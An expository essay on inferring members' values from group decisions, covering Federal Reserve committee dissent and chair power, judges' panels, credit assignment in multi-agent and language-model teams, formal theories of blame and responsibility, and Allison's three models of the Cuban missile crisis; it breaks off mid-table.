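*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compares what committee members said with how they voted at meetings between 1989 and 1997, when Alan Greenspan was chair. Voters officially dissented 7.5% of the time. In the discussions beforehand, voters disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time, and members without a vote that year disagreed 19.3% of the time. The two disagreement rates are corrected figures. The original article put them at 28% and 34%, and its abstract still says about 30%. The correction makes the gap between talk and votes much smaller, but some members still argued for one policy and then voted for another.

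The amount of disagreement also depends on which questions an observer counts. At the time, the committee decided on both a rate and a "bias", a statement about which way rates were likely to move next. In an earlier study of 40 meetings, Meade (2002), in *Central Bank Decisions*, found that 10.5% of voters spoke against Greenspan's rate, but only 70% expressed full agreement with both the rate and the bias. Meade thinks the remaining 30% probably overstates the real disagreement. Other researchers have concluded that the bias helped produce consensus. A member who wanted a higher rate could accept the current one in exchange for a hint that rates would soon rise, so her vote for the package wouldn't show that she liked the rate.

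Members had other reasons to vote with the chair. By tradition, those who preferred a different policy still supported the chair's proposal unless they found it unacceptable. Meade suggests that some may have worried that frequent dissents would weaken the Federal Reserve, or felt they should support the chair, who has to defend the decision in Congress. The Bank of England's committee, whose members are individually accountable for their votes, had a dissent rate of 16.6%, compared with 7.8% at the Federal Reserve between 1970 and 2002. But when Meade counted spoken disagreement, the two committees looked about equally divided. Someone who saw only the votes would have concluded that the Americans agreed with each other much more than the British did.

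### Following the chair

In *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (2023, revised December 2025), Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues studied the records of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990. Research assistants and then the researchers read what each participant said, which gave 4,772 observations, each of one person at one meeting. In 3,008 of these, they could work out what interest rate change the person wanted.

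On average, about 18% of participants still preferred a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the one the committee chose, and about 10% were at least half a point away. The committee's decisions followed the chair's stated preference much more closely than anyone else's. When the chair wanted a change one point larger, the actual change was 0.82 points larger on average. The corresponding increase was 0.42 points for governors, 0.39 for regional presidents with a vote and 0.34 for those without.

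Each of these numbers comes from comparing one member's preference with the decision, without holding the other members' preferences fixed, so it is not a decision weight. Suppose a chair decides everything, and a governor's preference equals the chair's plus some unrelated variation of the same size. The governor's figure would be 0.5, even though the governor has no influence. Members who read the same staff forecasts will often want similar things, so some of the 0.42 must come from agreement with whoever decides.

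Strong disagreement rarely led to a dissenting vote. A member whose preference was one percentage point further from the committee's was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent. Who chaired the committee mattered more. Members were about 12 points more likely to dissent under William Miller than under William McChesney Martin, and about five points more likely under Paul Volcker or Greenspan.

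Howes and colleagues also found that dissent was followed by a loss of influence. Each dissent in the previous four meetings weakened the link between a member's preference and the committee's decision by almost a fifth. They interpret this as punishment, but they also suggest that members may dissent when they see the committee moving away from them and can't stop it. In that case, the loss of influence would have happened anyway. The estimate also becomes statistically insignificant in one of the stricter versions of the test.

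If members do face consequences for dissenting, the number of dissents can change even when nobody's values have. A chair who is about to leave has less power to punish dissenters. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) noted in *How the Fed Makes Decisions* that disagreements had become unusually public as Jerome Powell's term as chair approached its end. Members may have wanted different things all along but had less reason to keep quiet as his term ran out.

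### Does the chair decide, or propose what will pass?

A chair whose proposals always pass may be very powerful or very good at guessing what the others will accept. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020), in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*, argue for the second explanation. They also think the preferences members state in meetings, especially the chair's, already take into account what the others will accept. If so, we should expect decisions to follow the chair's stated preference closely, and we can't tell from the 0.82 who has the power.

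Their model has two important people: the chair and the median member, who is in the middle when members are ranked by the interest rate they want. A change needs a majority, which in practice means the median's support, and the model also gives the chair a veto. Each meeting works as follows:

1. The chair proposes a rate and the committee votes.
2. If the proposal fails, the median may get a chance to make a counter-proposal. Otherwise the chair tries again.
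3. This continues until something passes, with a small risk in each round that talks break down and the old rate stays.

The chair knows that a counter-proposal is possible, so the chair works out what the median member would accept and proposes it at the start. The first proposal then passes, and nobody has to make a counter-proposal. How much the chair has to concede depends on how likely the median is to get a turn to propose. In the version that fits the data best, the committee changes the rate only by the amount wanted by whichever of the two prefers the smaller change, and leaves it alone if they want to move it in opposite directions.

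Riboni and Ruge-Murcia compare this with a model in which the chair is a dictator. The committee then adopts the chair's preferred rate whenever it is more than a quarter of a point from the old one. Suppose the chair wants a rate of 6% and the median wants 5%:

| Old rate | New rate if they share power | New rate if the chair dictates |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 5.5% | 6% |
| 7% | 6% | 6% |

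In the first row, a chair who shares power wants 6% but proposes 5% and wins the vote. The minutes would make the chair look successful.

The researchers compared the models using the rate decisions from 274 meetings between 1974 and 2008, along with the inflation and unemployment figures the committee had at the time. They didn't use anyone's stated preferences. They estimated each model's parameters, simulated the committee's decisions many times and compared the results with the actual decisions.

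| | Actual | Shared power | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings that left the rate unchanged | 53% | 56% | 7% |
| Changes of direction from one meeting to the next | 3% | 13% | 59% |
| Average error in predicting the rate | | 0.74 points | 1.73 points |

The shared-power model also did better for most individual chairs. Arthur Burns, chair from 1970 to 1978, is a partial exception, since the dictator model did better on one of the three criteria when unemployment was the measure of the economy.

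This is good evidence against a dictator who changes the rate whenever the latest figures give a reason to, but weaker evidence against a cautious one. A chair who decided everything but disliked frequent changes would also leave the rate alone at many meetings and rarely reverse course. The dictator model allows for very little caution, since it fixes the range in which the rate stays put at a quarter of a point either side. The shared-power model can make its range as wide as needed to fit the data, because the range is the gap between what the chair and the median member want. With unemployment as the measure of the economy, the estimates imply a gap of about 4.3 percentage points under Greenspan. Yet in Meade's study of 1992 to 1996, almost 90% of voters raised no objection to Greenspan's rate. Members may have hidden some of their disagreement, but it is hard to believe that they hid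 that much, so part of the estimated gap probably reflects caution.

Even if the shared-power model is right, it doesn't reveal what the chair wants. If the chair in the example wanted 5% and the median member wanted 6%, every new rate in the middle column of the first table would stay the same. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia acknowledge that their data can't show whether any of the chairs preferred higher or lower rates than the median member.

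In a different approach from 2005, described by Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, Henry Chappell and colleagues inferred each voter's preferred rate and estimated that Burns had a weight of about 40% to 50% in the decision. If the other 11 voters had shared the rest equally, each would have had about 5%. So if Burns had wanted 6% and everyone else 5%, the committee would have chosen about 5.5%. That is a lot of power for one person, but well short of a dictatorship. The estimate depends on the inferred preferences, though. If Burns stated a compromise instead of what he wanted, the decision would look closer to his wishes than it was. At a meeting in September 1977, he seems to have been searching for a majority, since he asked for a show of hands three times before making a final proposal, which passed by seven votes to five.

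A statement of the chair's view made before the others spoke would help settle the matter. There is none from Greenspan in the meetings, where he usually listened to a full round of opinions about the economy before proposing a rate. Private notes or a sealed recommendation would be better evidence.

Observers can also look at what happens when the voters change under the same chair. Fos and Xu (2024), in *Do the Voting Rights of Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Matter?*, studied the yearly rotation of votes among regional presidents across 472 meetings between 1969 and 2019. The rotation doesn't depend on economic conditions, so high inflation in a president's district doesn't affect whether she has a vote. When inflation differed substantially between districts, a district's inflation affected the national interest rate only if its president had a vote.

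This is difficult to explain if the chair alone decides, because presidents speak at the meetings whether or not they can vote. It fits the idea that the chair has to find a proposal the current voters will accept. The result is in some tension with the small difference that Howes and colleagues found between presidents with and without a vote, but their figures also include agreement that has nothing to do with influence, so the rotation is the better test. The result still doesn't show what the presidents value. A president from a high-inflation district may care more about her own region, or she may think the rest of the country will soon have the same problem.

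### Hawks, doves and what they believe

People who follow central banks call committee members who usually want higher interest rates "hawks" and those who usually want lower ones "doves". The usual explanation is that hawks care more about inflation and doves more about jobs. Howes and colleagues found that the two groups differed mainly in what they believed about the economy.

They first estimated how strongly each group's preferred rate responded to the staff's forecasts. If expected inflation rose by one point, hawks eventually wanted a rate 1.69 points higher and doves wanted one 1.60 points higher. The responses to economic growth were also almost the same, at 0.25 and 0.26. But members with different values can respond in the same way, because a response depends on both what a member wants and what she thinks will work. A member who hates inflation but thinks small rate changes are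 very effective might want the same increase as a member who minds inflation less but thinks large changes are needed.

The discussions give more direct evidence. The researchers scored members' remarks from 1 to 5 by whether they expected interest rates and the money supply to affect mainly output and jobs (1) or mainly prices (5). Doves consistently scored lower than hawks. Suppose two members would both accept a rise in unemployment if inflation fell by at least as much. One believes that a higher interest rate would cut inflation by 0.8 points and raise unemployment by 0.2. The other believes it would cut inflation by 0.2 points and raise unemployment by 0.8. The first will vote for the increase and the second against it, although they would accept the same trade-off.

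A person's beliefs can also change. In December 1968, Darryl Francis, the president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve Bank, described research by his staff suggesting that slower growth in the money supply would reduce inflation substantially with little loss of output. By February 1970, he cited new research suggesting that faster money growth would raise output with almost no effect on inflation. The first finding gave him a reason to tighten policy and the second a reason to loosen it, regardless of how much he cared about inflation.

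Members' stated objectives explained very little of the variation in the rates they wanted. However, members discussed the trade-off between prices and output clearly enough to score in only 588 of the 4,772 observations. They may also have chosen economic arguments to suit the policy they already preferred. *Appropriate Monetary Policy and Forecast Disagreement at the FOMC* (Schultefrankenfeld, 2017) found that members who voted for higher rates than the majority also forecast higher inflation and lower unemployment, with no sign that they exaggerated their forecasts to support their position. This makes it more likely that members' stated beliefs were sincere.

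Riboni and Ruge-Murcia's model assumes the opposite, that all members agree about how the economy works and about the ideal inflation rate, and differ only in how much worse they consider inflation above that rate than below it. Each member's preferred interest rate is the sum of a personal constant and responses to inflation and output that are the same for everyone. The constant depends on both the member's values and the "neutral" real interest rate, at which policy neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. A member who believes the neutral rate is one percentage point higher than her colleagues think will want an interest rate one percentage point higher at every meeting. Her votes would look the same as those of a member who shares her colleagues' beliefs but dislikes high inflation more.

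Other beliefs are easier to distinguish from values because their effects change with the economy. Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025), in *Policy by Committee*, studied members' forecasts and used a language model to extract their arguments from the transcripts of 365 meetings between 1976 and 2019. Some members believed that inflation responds strongly to unemployment. They forecast higher inflation than their colleagues when jobs were plentiful and lower inflation when unemployment was high. Such a member may look like a hawk in a boom and a dove in a recession. An observer who sees only a boom can't distinguish this member from one who disliked inflation more, who would tend to look like a hawk in both.

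Laarits and colleagues also found that the committee gave more weight to members whose forecasts had recently been accurate, and that these members were less likely to dissent. This suggests another explanation for the apparent punishment of dissenters. A member whose view of the economy fits the recent data badly may dissent more and persuade fewer people, without anyone punishing her for dissenting.

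### Listening to the others and being recorded

A member's stated position may already include what she has learned from her colleagues. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that inflation is becoming a problem, and she will recommend a higher rate if the chance is above 50%. A colleague who is right 70% of the time speaks first and recommends raising the rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that inflation is a problem is now

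(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.61

and she recommends a higher rate too. Her values are the same as they were ten minutes earlier.

*Sequential Deliberation in Collective Decision-Making* (López-Moctezuma, 2018) builds a model on this principle and fits it to the recommendations members made between 1970 and 2008. In the model, each member has a bias towards higher or lower rates, has private information of a certain quality, and hears the recommendations of everyone who spoke earlier. The model can separate these influences partly because the speaking order varied between meetings. The estimates imply that in 36% of meetings, a typical member would make a different recommendation after listening to earlier speakers than she would using only her own information.

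The 36% comes from simulating what members would have said if they had heard nothing, so these changes of mind were inferred rather than observed. The model explains 92% of the recommendations, while a version without learning explains 76%. An earlier study of the Burns years found no evidence of learning, which López-Moctezuma attributes to its assumption that every member was equally well informed. Bhattacharjee, Holly and Wasseja (2024), in *Network Structures and Heterogeneity in Policy Preferences at the FOMC*, also found that members' preferred rates depended on one another's under both Burns and Greenspan. Regional presidents tended to move together and in the opposite direction from governors. That could be learning or strategy. A president who expects the governors to push for low rates might ask for a higher rate than she wants, to pull the compromise towards her. In either case,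 the first speaker's statement is probably better evidence of her own view than the last speaker's is of hers.

Members also have to consider who will read their words. Until 1993, most had no reason to think the public would ever see a full record of their discussions. That autumn, Greenspan told Congress that the meetings were being taped, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported in 2008 that members became less inclined to dissent from the chair once they knew the public would eventually read what they said. An earlier study by Meade found that the official dissent rate under Greenspan fell from 8.9% before 1994 to 3.6% afterwards.

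Publication may not explain the whole fall in official dissents. An older study found that dissents become rarer the longer a chair stays in office, perhaps because more of the governors were appointed in the same period. But Howes and colleagues thought publication had a serious enough effect that they ended their data in 1990. The transcripts from after 1993 are just as detailed, but someone trying to learn what members wanted might prefer the older ones, because the speakers didn't expect them to be published.

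### Judges who would rather agree

Appellate judges also tend to agree in public. The US Supreme Court of the late 1800s is an extreme example. A 2001 study that Meade cites found that its justices disagreed in 40% of private conference votes but only 9% of published decisions. Some may have changed their minds in between, but probably not so many.

Fischman's study of three-judge panels, which found much more disagreement than dissent, had to use a statistical model to estimate the disagreement that judges didn't express. As a simplified example, suppose a judge thinks that a share a of asylum appeals should succeed. When her two colleagues disagree with her, she dissents with probability d and otherwise votes with them. If she sits with two judges who reject every appeal, she will vote to allow a × d of them. If she sits with two who allow every appeal, she will vote to reject (1 − a) ×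 d.

If she votes to allow 10% of appeals with the strict pair and to reject 15% with the lenient pair, the two figures add up to d = 25%, so she dissents from a quarter of the decisions she disagrees with. Dividing 10% by 25% gives a = 40%, the share of appeals she wants to allow. An observer who saw her only with the strict pair would think she wanted to allow 10%.

The calculation assumes that both panels hear similar cases and that she is equally willing to dissent in either direction. If she finds it easier to speak up for an asylum seeker than against one, there are two unknown dissent rates, and the two figures no longer determine a. It also assumes that when she goes along with her colleagues, she still disagrees with them. If they sometimes persuade her, the 40% describes what she thought before she heard their arguments, and some of the votes that look like concessions reflect what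 she had come to want.

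## Does credit for an outcome show who wanted it?

An observer who can't find out what the members of a panel or committee wanted may still be able to work out what each of them contributed to the result. Managers try to do this when they divide bonuses, and so do developers who train several AI systems to work as a team. But the member who contributed most to an outcome didn't necessarily want it most. Methods for assigning credit start from a score for the outcome, such as a profit or the number of houses saved from a fire, and calculate how much each member added to it. The calculation doesn't depend on whether any member cared about the score.

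### What one member's action was worth

Developers often give every agent in a team the same reward, based on how well the team did. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, points out that an agent then gets the same reward whether its action was useful, redundant or ineffective. The multi-agent credit assignment problem is how to give each agent feedback on its own contribution.

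One solution is the difference reward, which compares the actual outcome with what would have happened if one agent had taken a default action, such as doing nothing. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write it as

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here r is the team's reward, s is the situation, u lists everyone's actions, u₋ᵢ lists the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ is agent i's default action. Suppose two ground crews and an aircraft save 50 houses from a fire. Without the aircraft, the crews would have saved 30, so the aircraft's difference reward is 20. If both crews cleared the same strip of ground, removing either one would not change the number of houses saved, so each crew's difference reward is zero even though the strip saved 30 houses.

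The difference reward also depends on the choice of default. If the aircraft would otherwise have dropped its water elsewhere and saved 15 houses there, its difference reward is only 5.

To calculate a difference reward exactly, developers have to rerun events without the agent's action. Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA, avoids this by training a "critic", a model that predicts the team's future reward for each action an agent might take. An action's credit is its predicted reward minus a counterfactual baseline, the average prediction across the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. Suppose the critic predicts 10 if a crew digs, 4 if it sprays water and 1 if it waits, and the crew does these 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The baseline is 6.4, so digging gets a credit of 3.6. A crew that always dug would get no credit for digging, because its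 baseline would also be 10. By this measure, someone who reliably does the most useful thing gets no credit, even if she is reliable because she cares about the result.

A third approach, value decomposition, splits the team's predicted reward into a part for each agent, much as Bonhomme's additive model splits a team's output among its members. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* that such methods assume agents repeat simple actions in similar situations. The methods are therefore a poor fit for language models, which rarely write the same message twice.

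In 2017 COMA did better than rival learning methods in battles from the video game StarCraft, but Moghaddasi's results from a simulated wildfire are less encouraging. Eight agents, including hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight the fire, and researchers can rewind the simulation to any moment and replay it with the same random events. The burn score, where lower is better, was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards from replays. A critic like COMA's did no better than the shared reward. Moghaddasi's critics explained about 90% of the variation in the team's results, yet the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay. So someone can predict a team's results well and still be badly wrong about how much difference each member makes.

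Teams of language models can be easier to replay, because a written record may contain everything that later members read. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) go back to one message, replace it with an alternative and let the rest of the team finish the task again. With four runs for each alternative, their ranking of the alternatives had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 runs, compared with 0.29 for a critic's ranking. Two 16-run rankings have a correlation of 0.73, so the replay method was close to the best possible score.

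In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) remove a whole agent instead. In their teams, a Thinker writes some reasoning that a Solver uses to answer a math problem. The Thinker's credit depends on how much better the pair does than the Solver alone, so it gets none when the Solver would have been right anyway. This raised accuracy on the main test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models in one comparison. Results on other tests were mixed, and one model's accuracy on a competition test fell from 57.5% to 45%.

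Nobody can rerun a committee meeting with one remark changed. Chen and colleagues' method also has no guarantee when the record omits something that affects later events, and minutes omit members' memories, moods and private conversations. So credit assigned to people is nearly always a prediction, like the critics' estimates in the wildfire study.

### Dividing up the whole outcome

Difference rewards need not add up to the outcome. In the fire example they came to 20 houses out of 50. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides up the whole amount. Imagine that the members join one at a time in a random order, and that each gets credit for whatever her arrival adds. Her Shapley value is her average credit over all possible orders:

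φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of members, v(S) is what a group S would achieve without the others, and the sum covers every group that doesn't include member i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. If the aircraft adds 20 houses no matter who else is there, its Shapley value is 20. Whichever crew arrives first adds 30 and the other crew adds nothing, so each crew gets 15.

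The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that always meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group achieves.
- Symmetry: two members who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
- Null player: a member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: a member's share of two separate tasks combined is the sum of her shares of each.

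The same formula can measure voting power. Suppose director A has two votes on a company's board, B and C have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. A group achieves 1 if it has at least three votes and 0 otherwise, so in each order the credit goes to the director whose arrival brings the total to three or more.

| Order of arrival | Who brings the total to three |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
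| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A has 4/6, or 2/3, of the power, and B and C have 1/6 each, although A has only half the votes. The calculation uses only the number of votes and the quota, not what anyone wants, so the shares would be the same whether A liked every proposal, disliked every proposal or knew nothing about them.

Power shares also don't show how much an approval reveals about each director. If three directors have one vote each, each has 1/3 of the power under both majority rule and unanimity. But an approval proves that all three were in favor only if the rule is unanimity. An observer is better off using the rule itself. On the board with 2, 1 and 1 votes, B and C can't reach three votes without A, so A must have voted for anything that passed.

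Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because each extra member doubles the number of possible groups. Twenty members can form more than a million. Researchers therefore often use approximations, which can miss important contributions. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) found that, in teams of language models, difference rewards identified the decisive turns in a discussion better than approximate Shapley values did. The Shapley estimates gave steady credit for routine behavior such as maintaining consensus.

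### Credit without desire

Suppose all three members of a committee want a project and vote for it under majority rule. Changing any one vote would not change the outcome, so each member's difference reward is zero. If one member had voted against the project, the other two would each have a difference reward of 1, because the project would have needed both their votes, even though they wanted it no more than before. Shapley values avoid the zeros in the unanimous vote by giving each member 1/3, but they would do the same if all three had voted reluctantly.

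Differences in skill make credit an even worse guide to desire. On the earlier committee, Ruth wrote the cost study that made the project workable but hoped it wouldn't go ahead, while Jens wanted it most and did nothing to help. Suppose the project is worth 10 with Ruth's study, 12 if Omar helps as well, and nothing without the study. Omar adds 2 if he arrives after Ruth and nothing if he arrives before her, so his Shapley value is 1. Ruth's is 11 and Jens's is zero, even if Jens would have helped had he known how. Ranking the members by credit therefore reverses their ranking by how much they wanted the project.

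Moghaddasi describes D++, a variant of the difference reward for tasks that succeed only if several agents act together. D++ measures how the outcome would change if copies of an agent were added. If a committee rejects a proposal 2–1, two extra copies of the lone supporter would turn the defeat into a 3–2 win, so she would get credit where the ordinary difference reward gives her none. But adding copies of Jens, however many, would not increase the project's value.

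### What people knew and could have done

Formal theories of responsibility and blame use information that credit leaves out. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, for example, depends on what each person knew. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add what it would have cost a person to act differently:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost)/N

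Here δ is how much less likely the bad outcome would have been if she had taken another action. The estimate can be her own or one she ought to have made. With the second kind, a doctor can't escape blame by not reading a drug's warnings. N determines how much the cost matters. If she had several alternatives, the one that gives the highest figure counts. Suppose Omar could have made a harmful project 50 percentage points less likely by opposing it, at a personal cost of 20. If N is 100, his blameworthiness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If he would have lost his job, which he values at 90, it drops to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

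The formula gives odd results for large groups. Imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each is almost sure that ten others will, so each thinks his own choice makes no difference and has a blameworthiness close to zero, even though together they destroy the fish. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) therefore start with the blameworthiness of the whole group, which depends on how hard it would have been for its members to coordinate. They then divide it among the members using the Shapley value.

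In one of their examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill. All seven agree that it would be better if the bill passed, but some of them would please their constituents by voting against it, as long as it passes anyway. Five vote no and the bill fails. Suppose a member who voted no believed that each colleague had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that social pressure could have raised that chance. Her blameworthiness is 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000, and 0.120 if it would have cost her 500. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still has a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have pressured the others. Every member therefore bears some blame for the bill's failure, even though none of them wanted it to fail.

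Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley approach to outcomes that depend partly on chance. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they collide. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The probability of a crash is therefore:

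- 12% if both brake
- 60% if only the second brakes
- 20% if only the first brakes
- 100% if neither brakes

Averaging over the two possible orders gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24. These add up to 0.88 because the remaining 0.12 was unavoidable. Both cars did the same thing and had the same goal of saving time without crashing, but the first has more responsibility because it was more likely to have been able to stop.

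Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action not affected that outcome. In one of their examples, Louis wants his cousin Rufus dead and plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis intends to kill Rufus, but he intends to kill Sibella only if he wants her dead too. The bomb and the victims are the same either way. Applying the definition requires knowing Louis's utility function, which an observer trying to infer his values doesn't know.

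### Can responsibility go missing?

In 1980 Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning responsibility to individuals for something a group has clearly caused the "problem of many hands". *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives the example of three factories that together kill the fish in their area, though none could have prevented it alone. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, nobody is responsible for killing the fish. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap or void.

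In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) find such gaps in ordinary committees. They consider someone responsible only if, at some point, she could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. No member of a three-person committee that decides by secret majority vote can do this. Even if the vote is 2–1, a member of the majority couldn't have known when she voted that switching would change the result. But under Chockler and Halpern's measure, she is fully responsible.

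Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure always leaves someone responsible if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, at some point one person has the power to settle the question either way. An example is a dean who can decide a matter herself or refer it to a committee. Under their definition of responsibility, she is responsible for whatever the committee decides, but that is hardly evidence that she favored it. Naumov and Tao remark that administrators often delegate unpopular decisions to avoid making them. If the dean did so, we learn only that she didn't want to be the one who chose.

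Whether there is a gap depends on the definition of responsibility. As Naumov and Tao note, Duijf and Van De Putte studied votes on several connected criteria, like the three workers' vote on the safety device, and defined responsibility by whether members had made their best effort. Their conditions for avoiding gaps don't mention dictatorship. Friedenberg and Halpern's method leaves no blame unassigned, because the efficiency condition requires the members' shares to add up to the group's total. They acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject this condition. In 1968 Cooper compared some collective failings to the flavor of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine and can't be divided among them.

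An observer studying members' values doesn't have to settle this dispute, because being responsible for a decision is different from wanting it. All three members of Naumov and Tao's committee may have wanted a decision that none of them is responsible for, and Friedenberg and Halpern's seven members share the blame for one that nobody wanted.

### When credit is evidence of values

A person's contribution is better evidence of what she wanted if she made it voluntarily, she gave something up to make it, and the observer has evidence of her effort besides the result. Suppose Ines spends ten free weekends campaigning for a new library, and each weekend is worth $200 to her. She expects her work to raise the chance of success from 40% to 60%. If the library is her only reason for campaigning, it must be worth at least $2,000/0.2, or $10,000, to her.

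Now suppose a more skilled organizer gives up the same ten weekends, places the same value on them and expects to raise the chance from 40% to 90%. Her work is worthwhile if the library is worth at least $4,000 to her. She would deserve more credit if it were built, but her effort is weaker evidence of how much she wanted it, because someone who cared much less would also have found the work worthwhile.

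All three conditions matter. If Ines's employer had told her to campaign, the weekends she spent on it might only show that she wanted to keep her job. If the observer had guessed her hours from the quality of the campaign, he might have mistaken talent for effort. He also needs to know what effect she expected to have, which may be very different from the effect she had. Doing little is weak evidence of indifference, since someone like Jens may care a great deal but have nothing useful to offer.

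Ines may also have had other reasons, such as enjoying the work or wanting to impress a neighbor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner try to allow for such reasons in their definition of praiseworthiness. People earn more praise for actions that take more effort, but none for outcomes they didn't intend. The definition counts only the least effort that would have worked equally well, because any further effort may have had another purpose.

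Their test for intention suggests that an observer could look at what people do once the outcome is secured. If the city approves the library halfway through the campaign and Ines stops giving up her weekends, she probably gave them up because she wanted the library. If she keeps meeting the other campaigners every Saturday, she may have been there for their company.

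## How much of an organization's behavior comes from its members' values?

Ines campaigned for the library in her own time, without being paid or told to. Most people in organizations are paid and told what to do. A bank clerk who turns down loan applications may think the bank's lending rules are too strict but follow them because her manager expects it and she needs the salary.

Herbert Simon, who studied administration in the 1940s, wrote that employees have a zone of acceptance, a range of instructions they will follow without considering whether they agree. Within that range, an employee's behavior mainly reflects what her manager wants. Bonuses also hide employees' preferences. Suppose a clerk gets $80 for each insurance policy she sells. A sale shows only that she doesn't dislike selling the policy enough to give up $80. She may think the policy is excellent, or she may dislike selling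 it and want the money. A refusal is more informative, because it shows that she would rather give up $80 than make the sale.

### The firm as a coalition

The clerk's manager also has a manager, and different managers want different things. In 1962 James March described the business firm as a political coalition, an idea he and Richard Cyert developed the next year in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. Philosophers disagree about whether an organization can be an agent with aims of its own, but Cyert and March held that only individuals have goals. On their account, managers, workers, shareholders and others make demands on the firm, and its official goals are the demands they have gotten into its budgets and targets.

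This bargaining leaves many conflicts unsettled, and Cyert and March described how firms keep operating despite them. Each department deals with its own part of a problem. Firms only need good enough results on each goal, so they can meet several at once even if the goals conflict. Managers tend to deal with goals one at a time, starting with whichever is causing trouble.

Suppose a furniture company's sales staff want to offer 40 models, because customers like a choice, and its production staff want to make 10, because long runs are cheaper. When orders fall in spring, the managers listen to sales and the company makes 35 models. When costs rise in autumn, they listen to production and cut the range to 15. Each department still wants what it wanted before, though an observer might think that people at the company had changed their minds about variety. If we model both decisions as weighted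 averages of 40 and 10, the sales staff's weight has to fall from 83% to 17% within a few months.

Organizations also do many things that nobody there has recently decided to do. For example, a rule that staff must get three quotes for any purchase over $500 may have been written by a manager who worried about corruption and retired 20 years ago. The people who follow it now may not share that worry, so the organization's behavior partly reflects the values of someone who has left.

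### One blockade, three explanations

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. The political scientist Graham Allison explained this decision in three ways, first in a 1969 article and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Each explanation would lead an observer to a different conclusion about what the officials wanted.

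Model I treats the government as one rational person. Kennedy's advisers considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an attack. It left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether to risk a clash, and any fighting would begin at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States had the advantage. On this account, the officials all wanted to remove the missiles without a nuclear war and chose the best way to do it.

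Model II treats the government as a collection of organizations that follow routines, and its leaders can choose only from what those organizations know how to do. According to Allison, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred a "surgical" air strike that would destroy the missiles and little else. But the Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and its version of the strike also targeted storage depots, airports and artillery. American manuals classified the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to make extensive bombing necessary. A general also told Kennedy that the Air Force could guarantee no more than 90% effectiveness. The limited strike became a real option only in the second week, when a closer study showed that the missiles took six days to move and reassemble. If this account is right, the choice of a blockade doesn't show that Kennedy preferred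 it to a surgical strike, because he thought such a strike was impossible.

In Model III, the decision results from bargaining between officials with different aims and different amounts of power. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, first argued that the missiles made little strategic difference and that the United States shouldn't start a crisis over them. When he realized the president would respond strongly, he supported the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. The heads of the armed forces saw an opportunity to get rid of Castro.

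| | Model I: one chooser | Model II: routines | Model III: bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | Thought a blockade better than an air strike | Preferred a limited air strike but thought it impossible | Wanted a strong response, but found it hard to order a strike his brother had condemned |
| McNamara | Thought a blockade better than doing nothing | Chose from the options the military gave him | Would rather have done less |
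| Military leaders | Wanted the missiles removed at the least risk | Offered the plans they already had | Wanted to invade |

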